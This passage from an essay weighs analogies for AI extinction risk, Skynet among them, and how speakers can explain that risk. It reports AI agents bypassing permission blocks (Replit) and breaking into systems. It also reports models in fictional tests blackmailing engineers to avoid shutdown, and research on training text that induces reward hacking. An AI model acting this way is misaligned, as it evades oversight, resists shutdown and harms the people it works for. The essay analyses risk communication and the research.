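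The gold also doesn't try to stop Midas from changing his mind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used a closer story, in which a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Wiener's point was that when a machine works faster than people can follow, they may not realise they should turn it off until it is too late. The comparison is still imperfect, because the sorcerer comes home and puts things right.

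Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which uses everything within reach to do it, including the planet and the people on it. A reader of Slow Boring described this thought experiment, and the game based on it, as "the real revelation" about AI safety. It gets the scale of the danger right, and it shows that a machine could kill everyone without disliking anyone. But most strangers need to hear the whole story first, and it is the silliest one on the list, so a speaker who fears that Skynet sounds ridiculous has little to gain by using it instead. It is also open to LeCun's objection to open-ended goals and Thorstad's objection to single-minded machines.

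The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has suggested an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is out. Anyone who lived through Covid-19 can picture that, and software can also copy itself from one computer to another. The comparison supports acting early, by securing laboratories and restricting the riskiest research. But a virus doesn't make plans or pretend to be safe while its makers are watching, and that kind of deception is what makes Christiano's second scenario so hard to prevent. Listeners may also take the comparison literally, because people separately worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

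Russell's gorilla problem is easy to grasp and gets the motive about right, since people have pushed gorillas towards extinction without hating them. It also locates the danger in intelligence rather than in weapons or metal bodies. A reader of Slow Boring made the same comparison with mice and frogs, which cannot understand human behaviour, but concluded that our replacement by machines is as inevitable as evolution and no sadder than the loss of the dinosaurs. The comparison leaves room for this fatalism because gorillas had no say in whether humans appeared, while people are choosing to build AI. Russell has also backed away from the comparison under questioning. Fortson pointed out that humans were the gorillas in this scenario and asked why a superior machine would keep working for them. Russell replied that it was a mistake to assume machines would treat people as people have treated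 other species, which is close to what LeCun says about Skynet.

The table compares these with a real incident, a plain statement of the risk, and Skynet. The entries are judgements, since nobody appears to have tested the whole list on listeners.

| What the speaker offers | Familiar? | Motive | Means | Scale | Action it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet | Yes | Roughly right | Software in control of weapons, but an open war | Nearly everyone | Keep AI away from weapons |
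| Philip Morris | Fairly | Right about companies, nothing about AI | Wrong | Too small | Regulate and sue the companies |
| HAL 9000 | Fairly | Right | Good: deception and control of equipment | One crew | Switch it off |
| King Midas | Yes | Right about mistaken goals, nothing about resistance | None | One household | Word the goal carefully |
| Paperclip maximiser | Mainly to people who follow AI | Right, but too single-minded | Vague | Right | Avoid open-ended goals |
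| Engineered virus | Yes | None | Good on spread, wrong on planning | Large | Contain it early |
| More capable species | Yes | Right, if machines behave like us | Vague | Right | Don't build it, or accept it |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Not to most people | Right | Right for today's AI | Too small | Better testing and security |
| "AI could cause human extinction" | Needs no background | Missing | Missing | Right | Whatever the speaker adds |

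Skynet is a better comparison than its reputation suggests. HAL is better on motive and means, and the gorillas and paperclips are at least as good on scale, but each is weak somewhere that Skynet is passable. A speaker who avoids the film for accuracy therefore has to choose a replacement carefully. Comparing AI to Philip Morris, for example, corrects the mistaken idea that robots hate us but leaves out extinction.

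### The case against all of them

Some people who think about AI risk would use none of these analogies. They object that speakers offer an analogy as an explanation, and then listeners, and often the speakers themselves, treat it as evidence. A comparison with a virus or a gorilla sounds like a model of how AI will behave, but nobody has such a model, and the listener is left with a detailed picture based on a shallow resemblance.

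Speakers also tend to pick whichever analogy suits their conclusion. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear your face off when grown. A comparison to raising a golden retriever would have suggested the opposite. The chimpanzee comparison shows that good treatment might fail to produce a safe adult. To learn how likely that is, someone would have to count all the comparable cases, including retrievers.

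The critics would prefer that speakers argue directly from how companies train AI and what it does. They forecast systems that have learned from human writing, that companies inspect and select, and that customers want to be able to trust. Such systems would be unlike either a chimpanzee or an invading alien.

The best reply is that this forecast depends on intuition too. People who call it a straightforward extrapolation of present trends are assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and that assumption is harder to challenge than the chimpanzee analogy because they haven't presented it as a comparison. Most listeners also need something concrete. People who make this reply suggest giving two analogies that lead to different conclusions and explaining where AI falls between them.

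Robert Wiblin did something like this in the interview with Cotra when he brought up people who think of AI as a tool. Cotra offered Google Maps as an example, then said the comparison fails because engineers decided what Google Maps should look like and wrote code to match, and nobody produces a modern AI system that way. A listener learns more from that difference than from either analogy alone. The critics answer that Google Maps was an easy target, because few well-informed optimists think of AI like that. So the second analogy has to be one that the other side would use.

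When the listener mentions *The Terminator*, the complaint about selection is weaker because the speaker didn't choose the film. The complaint about evidence still applies in full, as it does to any film.

### Leaving the comparison out

A speaker can instead describe a real incident. Engagious' August groups responded well to the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* recounts a smaller incident at Replit, which makes programming tools. Replit told an AI agent not to edit a critical file, but the agent edited it anyway because that was the most natural way to solve its problem. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change.

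Laboratory tests come closer to Skynet's motive. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The result is striking, but the speaker has to say that the dilemmas were fictional. Otherwise, a listener who looks the story up and finds that no real engineer received a threat will reasonably wonder what else the speaker left out.

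Real incidents accurately show why and how an AI might cause harm, and anyone can check them, but the harm is far smaller than extinction. Someone who hears about Replit may conclude that the company needs better file permissions, and on that evidence alone they would be right. To connect the incident to extinction, the speaker has to explain what the same behaviour would mean in a system that people could not stop. The incident makes that prediction easier to imagine but does not prove it.

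A plain statement has the opposite strengths. It makes clear how serious the speaker thinks the danger is and what they want done. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control. According to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026), he called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and quoted the statement by scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He asked the government to recognise the threat publicly, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

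He was less clear about why it would happen. On the idea that people could pull the plug, he said that the AI systems "simply would not allow us to", and recommended "a wonderful film", *Ex Machina*, in which an AI prevents it. Lord Fairfax had prepared the speech with help from ControlAI, but he still relied on a film to explain the mechanism. The film was a reasonable choice because its machine escapes by winning over a visitor, much as Yudkowsky's clever prisoner would, but that machine is another android. Russell explains the same point in two sentences, without a film, using his example of the coffee robot.

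### *Slaughterbots*

Russell has also used fiction, but he had it made for the purpose. *Slaughterbots*, the short film about killer drones that he released with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, makes one argument, that such weapons are possible with existing technology and governments should ban them. Russell told Fortson that two people in a truck could launch them by the million, making them a weapon of mass destruction. The film has no time travel or heroic resistance, and its machines have no goals of their own, because people decide whom they kill. At the end, Russell appears and tells viewers what he wants them to take from it.

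A claim that specific can be tested. According to Russell, the Swiss defence department built its own slaughterbot after seeing the film, to find out whether it could. One working drone is far from a swarm, and Russell is an advocate for the film, but nobody could run even a limited test like this for Skynet.

A film like this about misalignment would be harder to make. *Slaughterbots* could show the weapon because engineers already understood the parts. Researchers don't agree on how a superintelligence would take control, so a scriptwriter would have to choose one route and would again face Yudkowsky's problem of added detail. A film about the Hugging Face break-in would avoid this problem, though audiences might see it as a story about computer security. A speaker who used *Slaughterbots* to explain superintelligence would create the confusion that Russell's rule for interviewers is meant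 to prevent.

A different objection to stories about hostile AI concerns their effect on AI models. Companies train these models on vast amounts of text, so a model might learn from stories and warnings that AI systems turn on people, and then behave that way. A forum post, *consider keeping your threat models private*, applied this to people who discuss AI risk in public. It drew on an experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, in which documents that only discussed a model's tendency to cheat on tasks could make it cheat more or less. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and gave them thousands of choices between a safe action and a misaligned one. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about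 AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, as about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding the same amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. But the bad examples made no difference on a second set of questions that the documents didn't cover, and after further training the model that had seen them did better than the ordinary one. When OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the idea on a larger model, the effect mostly faded after training in reasoning and did not carry over to realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues do think science fiction most likely shaped their model's expectations of AI, and they reduced its rate of blackmail in tests from 65% to 19% with documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AIs. All these experiments used far more text than any speaker could produce.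 Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the main stage of training, roughly the content of 400,000 hour-long interviews. AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean", and thinks AI companies should filter their training text if the problem turns out to be real. The objection also gives no reason to prefer one answer about the film to another, because Piper's "no" and skluug's "yes" both put a story about murderous robots into the transcript.

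### Three answers to "So, like Terminator?"

Suppose the person asking saw *Terminator 2* years ago and mostly remembers Schwarzenegger. The speaker has time for a few sentences. A month later, the listener sees two news items, a video of a humanoid robot doing a backflip and a report that an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers.

The speaker could answer, "Yes. That might actually happen, and hardly anyone is trying to prevent it." The listener learns that a serious person thinks machines might wipe out humanity, and will probably fill in the rest from memory, with androids, a war and a resistance that wins. This listener would take the robot video for the first sign of trouble and the break-in for ordinary hacking. If a politician promised to ban robot soldiers, the listener might think the problem was solved. In skluug's own version, the speaker also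 rules out time travel and names Skynet, which helps, but doesn't rule out the androids.

The speaker could also say, "No, it doesn't look much like that," and stop. The listener would then stop picturing androids, but may well dismiss extinction too, because they have never heard of AI causing it any other way. They might decide that AI risk means biased software or lost jobs, which seem to have little to do with what the speaker meant. If the speaker names the danger straight away, as Vance's interviewer did, the listener knows how serious it is and has no false picture of it, but doesn't have a very clear picture either.

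The third answer accepts part of the film: "Skynet, yes. Robots and time travel, no. Companies are trying to build software far more capable than people, and nobody knows how to make sure it wants what we want. If it doesn't, it has a reason to stop us from switching it off." This serves the same purpose as Yglesias's version and adds the reason for the attack. The listener should associate the danger with software, understand that it doesn't require hatred, and still think that everyone might die. Of the two news items, only the break-in seems relevant.

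Even after hearing this, the listener may wrongly expect the danger to come from the armed forces, begin with an open attack and end in a war that people can win. The speaker could correct the last mistake by adding, "And there probably wouldn't be a resistance." The listener also hasn't heard any evidence that the danger is real, so it would be good to mention the break-in next.

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, addressed the same association in his annual lecture in October 2025, although nobody had asked him about a film. He warned of "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", then said, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" (McCallum, 2025, text of the speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). Like the third answer, this combines a denial with a warning, but McCallum did not accept any part of any film,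 so it is the second answer with the danger named straight away.

He handled the question of motive well by saying that AI might never "mean" us harm but that it would still be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. But he never mentioned extinction, and the passage came near the end of a long speech about terrorists, Russian saboteurs and Iranian plots, so a listener could have taken AI for one more security problem. CNN (2025) reported both the Hollywood remark and the warning. When Lord Fairfax quoted the lecture in the Lords less than three months later, he kept the part about evading human control, left out the Hollywood remark, and brought up extinction himself.
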